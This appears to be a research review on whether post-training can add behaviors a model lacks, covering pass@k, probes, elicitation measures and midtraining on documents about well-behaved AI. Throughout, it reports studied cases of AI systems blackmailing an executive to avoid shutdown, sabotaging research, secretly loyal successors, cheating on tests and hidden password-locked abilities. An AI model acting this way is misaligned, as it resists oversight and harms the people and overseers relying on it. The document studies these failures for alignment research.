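On tasks that a program can check, success over many attempts predicts the results of later training better than success on the first attempt. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B on different sets of worked math solutions. They then put the copies of each model through the same reinforcement learning and compared their final scores on seven math tests. The table shows how well three earlier measurements predicted the final ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings matched perfectly.

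| What differed between copies | Model | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@64 | Loss on unseen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | n/a |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | n/a |

Loss on unseen solutions measures how badly a model predicts worked solutions it did not train on. It rises when a model has trained on the same examples too many times. It does not fairly compare copies trained on different kinds of solutions, so the last two rows have no value for it.

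Single-attempt accuracy was misleading when a copy had studied a narrow set of examples thoroughly, so a developer who chose the most accurate copy would sometimes have chosen the wrong one. Copies that made eight passes through the same solutions were more accurate than copies that made two, but they did worse after reinforcement learning. Copies that studied only the shortest solutions also improved quickly at first and then gained less.

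These results have limits as a test for missing behavior. They compare versions of the same model, all of which could solve some problems, so they don't show what happens when pass@64 is zero. They also cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Predicting the final score was harder than predicting the ranking. For Mistral copies trained on different amounts of data, pass@64 explained about 57 percent of the variation in final scores, with a wide margin of error. Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of these comparisons because its final scores were close together whatever data it was trained on.

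Looking at how a model succeeds also helps. In the number-system experiment described earlier, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught three copies of a model to reason forward, backward or both ways. Before reinforcement learning, each copy solved about 80 percent of short problems. The next table shows their accuracy on longer ones.

| Copy | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
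| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both methods | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The forward-only copy looked best beforehand but hardly improved. The copy with both methods had been losing points because it used the wrong one half the time, which reward could correct. A simple program could sort the solutions by method. The invented company could likewise sort its assistant's replies into flattery, harsh corrections, mild corrections and changes of subject. Even if it finds no polite corrections, a few mild ones would give raters an intermediate step to reward.

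### Testing the parts and the whole

If a large sample contains no successes, the next question is what the model lacks. Qu proposes a protocol for answering it before tuning begins, so that nobody can adjust the diagnosis to fit the result:

1. Collect correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and split each one into an ordered series of steps.
2. Sample the model's own attempts at the whole problem, estimate pass@k, and read some of the successes to see how many were lucky guesses.
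3. Test each step with an isolated probe. The prompt supplies the result of the earlier steps and names the next operation, so the model only has to carry it out.
4. Give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. Repeating this with more and more steps produces a *handoff curve*.
5. Set a threshold for the whole task and another for the parts, and assign the model to a category.

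The score for the parts is the success rate of the weakest one, because a single unreliable step can spoil a solution. Together, the two thresholds separate the three cases described at the start: amplification, composition-limited and acquisition-limited. In the fourth combination, a model solves the whole task but fails the probes. It may be solving the task in a different way or taking a shortcut, or the probes may be faulty, so Qu recommends reading the successful solutions before drawing conclusions. The protocol includes no principled way to choose the thresholds.

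A hypothetical handoff curve for the flattering assistant shows what the fourth step could add. Suppose the assistant writes no polite corrections in 1,000 attempts, and still none when the prompt includes the correct calculation. But when its reply begins by saying that the investment has lost money, it completes the correction politely 600 times. The assistant can evidently word a correction, and giving it the calculation did not help, so it probably fails at deciding to contradict the user.

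Some rise in the curve is inevitable, since each step supplied leaves less for the model to do. One can allow for this by multiplying the model's success rates on the remaining steps, though this calculation is not part of the protocol. If three steps remain and the model completes each one 90 percent of the time in isolation, it should complete all three about 73 percent of the time. A much lower rate suggests that the model has trouble combining the steps. The published experiment includes no handoff curves, so nobody yet knows how well they predict the effect of training.

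The experiment tested the probes using F and G, the two operations on five-digit strings introduced at the start. The next table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The second column shows each model's accuracy on G alone.

| Earlier lessons | G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
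| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0–1% | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G, never combined | 100% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100% | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100% | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

There were 18 cases, including the models that learned only F. If we predict that reinforcement learning will help exactly those models that had already solved at least one test problem, we are right in 17 cases. Predicting from accuracy on G alone, we are right in only 13. In the third row, all three models had mastered the parts but only one improved, so mastery of the parts is a poor guide by itself.

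Each method also failed at least once. Counting successes failed for the Gemma model in the third row, which solved none of the 150 test problems but could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems, or 0.3 percent. If the test problems were similar, a set of 150 would contain no solvable ones about 64 percent of the time. By the rule above, up to about 2 percent of problems could still have been solvable, or about 40 in the training set. Sampling on the training problems would have avoided the mistake.

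The probes failed to detect G in the models in the second row, probably because their training data included G only in combination with F. Similarly, an assistant might fail a probe for tact that asks it to rewrite a blunt sentence politely, yet still be tactful with customers who complain about late deliveries.

The probes may provide useful information when there are no successes to count. Of the nine models that started with no successes, three passed the probe for G and six failed it. One of the three that passed learned, and none of the six that failed did, so this evidence rests on a single favorable case.

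### How easily does the model learn it?

A short trial of supervised training can give another clue. A few demonstrations may be enough to bring out a behavior the model already has, which researchers call elicitation, whereas a model that lacks a necessary skill will usually need to be taught it with many more examples. Before the trial, the model may fail every test in either case.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model has to learn. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A probability of one in eight is a loss of 3 bits, and a probability of 87 percent is a loss of 0.2. They then add up how far each of these losses exceeded the finished model's average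 loss on new examples:

> EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final average loss on new examples)

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and can reach 0.2. The first already has the skill, and its loss drops to 1 bit after one example and 0.2 after two. The second has to learn the skill, and its loss falls by the same small amount with every example until it reaches 0.2 after 1,000.

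| Training examples | Elicited: total bits | Elicited: bits per example | Taught: total bits | Taught: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.036 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.0036 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 0.00036 | 1,400 | 0.14 |

With only ten examples, the second model has the lower total because it has learned almost nothing. A fair comparison is at equal performance, where the second model needs nearly 400 times as much information. The information per example falls from the start when training elicits a skill, but it can rise for a while when training teaches one.

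*Bits That Count* reports these patterns in several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes one example was enough. Two controls make the interpretation more convincing. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the answers at random. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, a task that had needed teaching began to show the elicitation pattern, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

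The number of parameters that must change is a related measure. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half of the improvement from training the whole model. Training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95 percent of it, still a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model with billions. If such a small change brings out a behavior, the model probably already had most of what it needed. The paper presents this only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

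Both methods have drawbacks for a company that wants a tactful assistant. They need demonstrations of tactful behavior, and the evidence for them comes from supervised training, so it is unclear how well they predict the results of reinforcement learning. Models also tend to learn the format of an answer before its content. Donoway and colleagues therefore suggest scoring only the words that contain the answer, but this is harder to apply to a polite correction, because its wording is part of the behavior.

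The measurements also depend on the training algorithm, and no single cutoff works for every case. A sensible precaution would be to run the same trial on a behavior the model certainly has and on one it certainly lacks, then see which of the two the target behavior more closely resembles. These papers don't test this precaution for social behavior.

Quick learning also doesn't show which behavior the model has learned. If the demonstrations fit a substitute behavior equally well, the company may have elicited that instead.

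### When no program can check the answer

For honesty or tact, someone has to decide what counts as a success. The company could write a standard, for example that a reply must state the error plainly, give the right figure and not comment on the user's ability. It could then collect several hundred replies and have people or another model grade them. The best replies matter most, because a single genuine success shows that the model can produce the behavior. This procedure is an inference from the work on checkable tasks.

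Grading errors become serious when real successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1 percent of bad replies. The chance that at least one bad reply passes is 47 percent in a sample of 64 and 95 percent in a sample of 300. If a second grader with the same error rate independently checks the replies that pass, the chance of a false success in the sample of 300 drops to about 3 percent. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a person is a safer choice for the second check.

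A preference model is a poor substitute for a written standard because it may favor flattery, as the raters do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models on honeypots, fictional scenarios where an AI agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on its own good responses to similar scenarios. When another language model selected responses that avoided the misconduct, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting by the preference model's score worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations.

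If ordinary prompts never produce the behavior, developers can try to bring it out by describing it in an instruction, including several examples in the prompt, writing the first few words of the reply or steering the network's activity. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could attribute any failure to reveal it to the method. Fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt and prewritten openings worked moderately well, and steering was not effective.

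Failing to steer a model toward a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is missing. In other experiments, steering has changed which character a model plays, so it may be more useful for changing a model's manner than for revealing hidden skills. These models had also learned to conceal something on purpose, and a behavior that never came up in training might be easier or harder to find.

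A model that shows a behavior only when instructed already has that behavior, but not as its default. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude instructions about honesty, caution and respect for rules while it wrote responses to the training scenarios, and it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. They then removed the instructions and trained on these responses. Misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent after training on responses written without the instructions.

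### Telling the target from a substitute

A high success rate can mislead if the target and the substitute would do equally well on the prompts. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of the honest, tactful assistant and the people-pleaser who corrects only mistakes that nobody minds admitting. It gives invented probabilities that each would politely correct the user.

| The user's mistake | Honest character | People-pleaser | How much one correction favors honesty |
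|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled name | 98% | 97% | 1.01 times |
| A bad investment the user is proud of | 95% | 20% | 4.75 times |

Polite corrections of three different investment mistakes multiply the odds of the honest character by about 107. The same increase would take about 456 corrections of misspelled names, and small errors in the estimated chances could easily cancel the effect. A test should therefore not just reuse the training prompts.

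Writing better prompts requires guessing what the assistant does in place of the wanted behavior. Pairs of prompts that differ in one respect can help check the guess. The company could present the same claim about the investment once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant corrects the stranger but praises the user, it can find the error, and flattery is the likely problem. If it accepts the claim both times, it may not understand percentages. Other pairs could vary how confident the user sounds or how much money is at stake.

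This method follows from how probabilities work, so the arithmetic needs no experiment to confirm it. Whether developers can guess the right substitute is less certain. There is some evidence that the problem is real. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took models that had not yet had the usual alignment training and first trained them on documents discussing the values and conduct their developers wanted. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A test that only repeated the alignment prompts might well have missed the difference.

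Kutasov and colleagues used two simple variations that such tests could copy. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, they changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate was high in both cases. Its safety training seems to have become partly tied to the character named Claude. They also asked models what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the answers differed, even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who asked only about Claude could wrongly conclude that a model has the intended character when it has only learned what that character is like.

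### Do gains carry over to a separate audit?

After a short trial of tuning, developers can check whether the model has improved only on the kind of prompt they used. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model can do very well on one test without improving much elsewhere. Adding training scenarios that resembled the honeypots reduced misbehavior on the honeypots to about 1 percent, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. A much smaller dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, improved the honeypot results just as much and did better on the audit.

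Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released Anthropic model, showed the same weakness. Its training included scenarios like the honeypots, and it almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypot-like scenarios.

When gains fail to spread in this way, training may have strengthened a narrow substitute, such as being careful in scenarios that look like a familiar test. Or the trial may have been too short, or the audit may require an additional skill. Developers can tell these explanations apart by including audit questions that need no new skill and checking whether the gap shrinks with longer training.

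Developers should choose the audit questions before the trial and keep them out of the training data. Automated tools make broad audits easier. Anthropic gives the example of Petri, which measures common failures such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to get around a model's rules. But if developers keep revising the training until the audit improves, the audit gradually becomes another training target. Even a perfect score can miss rare failures. If a model never misbehaves in 300 audit conversations, its true rate of misbehavior in conversations of that kind could still be 1 percent.

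After the invented company rewards corrections about money, an audit might cover medicine, grammar and family history. It should include users who are grateful to be corrected and users who are not.

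## How can a missing behavior be added?

The remedy depends on what the model lacks. If it produces the behavior only rarely, developers can draw more samples or reward partial progress. If it has the parts of the behavior but never combines them, they can show it complete examples or start it on easier problems. If a part is missing, they have to supply it with demonstrations or with documents that the model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. In several experiments, such documents led models to choose better actions. But the gains were often smaller on tests unlike the documents, and some disappeared after further training.

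### Remedies for the tactful assistant

| What the assistant lacks | Remedy | What the invented company could do |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects users politely, but rarely | More samples, or credit for partial progress | Draw many more replies per prompt, or give some reward for stating the error and some for courtesy |
| It can find errors and it can be courteous, but it never does both at once | Complete examples, or a series of gradually harder cases | Write a few hundred polite corrections, or start with misspelled names and work up to bad investments |
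| It cannot work with percentages | Demonstrations or documents that teach the skill | Train it on worked percentage problems before tuning it for tact |

Sampling gets more expensive as the behavior gets rarer. If the assistant writes only one polite correction in a billion replies, paying someone to write one would be far cheaper than sampling replies until one appears.

Written examples only need to make the behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. If a few hundred examples raise the rate of polite corrections to 1 percent, a batch of 64 replies has a 47 percent chance of containing one. In Qu's experiment with strings, a hundred combined examples were enough. Training on a series of increasingly hard cases works more like Skinner's shaping of pigeons and, like dense reward, requires someone to know the intermediate steps.

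### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Some additions help because they change how a model approaches a problem. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) describes giving two models with 3 billion parameters the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Qwen reached an accuracy of about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working more often than Llama did. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on a small set of worked puzzles that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, this copy did at least as well as Qwen.

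Llama improved about as much from worked puzzles that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers as from ones with correct answers. Examples with meaningless filler instead of reasoning did not help, so length alone didn't cause the improvement. Ordinary mathematical text also worked after the researchers selected and reworked it to contain more checking and backtracking.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) studied the same kind of preparation in small models trained from scratch on generated arithmetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were slightly beyond its existing ability. Models could also learn to do familiar arithmetic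 in a different story setting, but only if that setting had appeared in pretraining. It was enough for the setting to make up about 1 percent of the pretraining data.

They also tested *midtraining*, further training on selected documents after most of pretraining is done. With the same total computation, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone. But these tests used arithmetic, where a program can check the answers, whereas a company that wants better conduct from its model has to decide what the training documents should say.

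### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Marks and colleagues propose adding new kinds of AI characters to the training data. Developers would generate stories and other descriptions of AI systems behaving admirably, then mix them into pretraining or midtraining. This material would matter most for traits that an ordinary likable character in a book doesn't need, such as comfort with being shut down or the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why, partly as an attempt to create such a character for post-training to draw out.

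Models can act on descriptions of themselves. Marks and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether descriptions of AI systems in general have a similar effect. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.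 The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated documents to match 2,671 questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

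| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The researchers tested them again on the questions that had matching documents, with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose earlier training included documents about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model whose earlier training used only ordinary text. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the average score across seven tests of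 ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Developers may not need to retrain a base model from scratch to use this method. Adding a tenth as many good documents at the very end of the base model's training worked nearly as well as spreading the full set throughout. After post-training, the model given documents at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model given them throughout.

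The two-option format makes these results hard to interpret. The model trained only on ordinary text already chose the aligned action 55 percent of the time, close to chance, so the aligned choice was never missing. An assistant in real use has to think of the good action itself and often take many steps to carry it out, which these small models couldn't do. The questions without matching documents had the same format and author, Claude Opus 4.5, so they differed only modestly from the training material.

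After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained only on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. This result is harder to explain, but Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Documents about bad behavior did lasting harm when the researchers added them late. The summary by Marks and colleagues, in which worse descriptions lead to a worse assistant, is therefore too simple.

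The model trained on the good documents also became slightly worse during post-training in several settings, perhaps because the safety examples used there dealt mostly with users' misuse of AI rather than with deception or power-seeking. The documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment either. Each model came from a single training run, so some differences between them may be due to chance.

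### Testing the documents on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test of the same documents. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and related questions, but no safety training.

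On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, good documents had no consistent advantage over bad ones. The copy trained on good documents did better than the copy trained on bad ones in a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test.

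The researchers also tested the copies as agents, for example by giving them programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more prominent, which could help a model learn good behavior later. This would fit the surprising improvement that Tice and colleagues saw in the model trained on bad examples. But it can't be the whole explanation, because before post-training the good documents had a far better effect than the bad ones. Whether the AI systems in the documents behave well seems to matter much more when the test closely resembles those documents than when it doesn't.

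The negative result may also be specific to these documents. They were all fictional scenarios, and the 340 million tokens the model read may have been too few. The experiment included no safety training, so it couldn't show whether the documents would have made such training work better.

### Writing one character into pretraining

The documents in those experiments describe AI systems from the outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead gave the future assistant a voice of its own throughout pretraining:

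1. They wrote a constitution and had another model apply it to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, writing a short first-person comment on each. They chose every document that a classifier had rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text.
2. They inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after a marker that signals a change of speaker, and trained the model on the documents and comments together.
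3. In post-training, they used conversations in which the assistant reflects on its values in the same voice. They call this step *persona binding*, because it attaches the character from pretraining to the assistant.

The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a percent to the training text. The main experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. Some models had the comments in their training text from the start, some only in midtraining, and others not at all.

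Models trained with the comments from the start followed the constitution best. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, they chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the comments only in midtraining did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but it made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, at least as effectively as adding them from the start.

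This conflicts with the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents work almost as well when added late. The two experiments used different documents, models and tests, so several differences could explain the conflict. One possible reason is that the questions in the earlier experiment were much closer to its documents. Adding documents late might be enough to teach a model what to choose in familiar situations without changing its priorities in unfamiliar situations.

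Starting early helped less at a smaller scale, improving choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At this scale, the comments had to be in the first person, since third-person comments left the model little better at following the constitution than no comments.

The benefit also depended on persona binding. The advantage on the dilemmas shrank when post-training used ordinary assistant replies to the same prompts. A company that buys a base model with a good character in it could therefore lose much of the benefit by training the model on conversations in a different voice.

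Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their evidence is that raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60 percent barely changed how well the models followed the constitution or handled the dilemmas. But they tried only supervised training, on 300,000 short conversations, and they measured values by the probabilities that small models assigned to listed options. Better post-training data might have had a larger effect.

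### Training on reasons

In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training Claude to advise users about ethical problems carried over to separate audits, unlike training it on scenarios that resembled the honeypot tests. Training on 3 million tokens of advice also improved the honeypot results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of those scenarios.

To produce this advice, Claude drafted and improved a user's question, answered it under instructions to follow the constitution, then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Models trained on the finished data misbehaved about 1 percent of the time. The rate was 19 percent without the final rewriting but only 2 percent without improving the questions, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

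The trained model reasoned differently when its own interests were at stake. In one scenario, an AI agent learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. By default, models that chose blackmail often argued that shutdown would prevent them from reaching their goal. After training on advice, the model considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown because the company had approved it through a legitimate process. No example in the training data had put the AI itself in such a position.

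Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before teaching them to act as assistants. Combining documents about the constitution with stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was written to address it. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

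Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than chats with the same information. The researchers think this is because models get most of their knowledge from documents. If an assistant in a chat states something the model has never read, the model may learn instead that assistants make things up.

More varied prompts also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary reinforcement learning prompts, misbehavior on the honeypots fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the task.

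Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than the result of a particular experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates real misconduct, including attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because training on advice about dilemmas can generalize better than training on copies of the test and still leave many situations uncovered.

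Training aimed at a test can also improve behavior that the test doesn't cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked on larger models and improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have favored methods with broad effects. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

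### Do the additions last?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use *elasticity* to mean a tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior when trained further. Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because text to which a model assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to store.

Suppose a model has learned from a large set of pretraining data, D₁, and a much smaller set of alignment data, D₂. Someone then adds a small amount of unrelated data, D₃. The theorem states that as D₃ grows, up to a constant factor,

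> rate at which the fit to D₂ worsens ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate at which the fit to D₁ worsens

If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring farther.

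In their experiments, further training quickly undid the effects of alignment, and the decline then slowed as the model approached its pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models given more alignment data in these experiments started out better but deteriorated faster when trained on bad examples. It adds that some new training examples do much more damage than others, especially those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

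The theory gives a reason to include examples of good conduct in pretraining, because a model that reverts to what it learned there might then behave better. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail was such a reversion. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so they think that when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. But the theorem covers a model that fits all the data at once, while real training happens in stages, so it doesn't show whether documents have a more lasting effect when a model reads them early.

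An added behavior can fade quickly with further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The first copy scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the second scored 40. After 2,500 unrelated training examples, the scores were 48 and 42, and after 5,000 both were about 52. The initial comparison was uneven because the first copy had learned from about 27 times as many tokens.

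The next table compares this with the other experiments in which researchers trained a model further after adding documents or comments.

| Experiment | Later training | Did it include safety examples? | What happened to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Conversations and preference pairs | Yes | Most of it remained |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on harmful requests | Yes | It remained, and the model kept improving |
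| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming | No | It remained only on questions close to the documents |
| Minder and colleagues | 60,000 chemistry examples | No | It weakened, but early comments kept their lead |
| Minder and colleagues | The same, plus 3,000 safety examples | Yes | Most of it returned |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 general instructions | No | The advantage over chat examples disappeared |

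Added behaviors lasted best when later training continued to use them. The clearest evidence comes from the chemistry experiment, because the safety examples were the only difference. Training on chemistry alone raised the success rate of one kind of harmful request from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. With the safety examples mixed in, the rate stayed at about 2 percent. There is at least one exception to this pattern. Tice and colleagues report that the effects of their documents also survived some harmless further training.

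Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest another reason why their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues had added theirs to a base model. If this order explains the difference, the invented company would need to add its documents before the model becomes an assistant. If later examples explain it instead, the company could protect its assistant's tact by including some polite corrections in every later round of training.

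### New behavior or better odds?

Most of these experiments started with models that already behaved well some of the time. In the blackmail test, the model avoided blackmail in 35 percent of cases before it was given any documents. Claude could already write good advice when given the constitution, and training made that kind of reasoning its default. These additions made an existing behavior more likely, which feedback might also have done.

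Documents can add knowledge. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of their constitution. A model without comments in its pretraining then never cited that article, because the article appeared nowhere in its training data. The model trained with comments from the start had learned about such articles only in pretraining, but it still cited them when answering users, on average 21 percent as often as after full post-training.

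The Pangolin experiment falls in between. The model could already write German, and the documents only linked the language to a name. The invented company may need only a similar link. Web text contains plenty of polite corrections, and documents could teach the model that its own assistant writes them.

Comfort with being shut down is harder to test for. A model that chooses to accept a shutdown might be playing a character who is at ease with it or one who resents it but obeys, and a question with two options can't distinguish them. To find out whether documents added the trait, developers could use open-ended prompts that the two characters would answer differently. They would start with a model that never shows the trait in many thousands of replies, train it on the documents, and then count how often the trait appears. None of these experiments did this.
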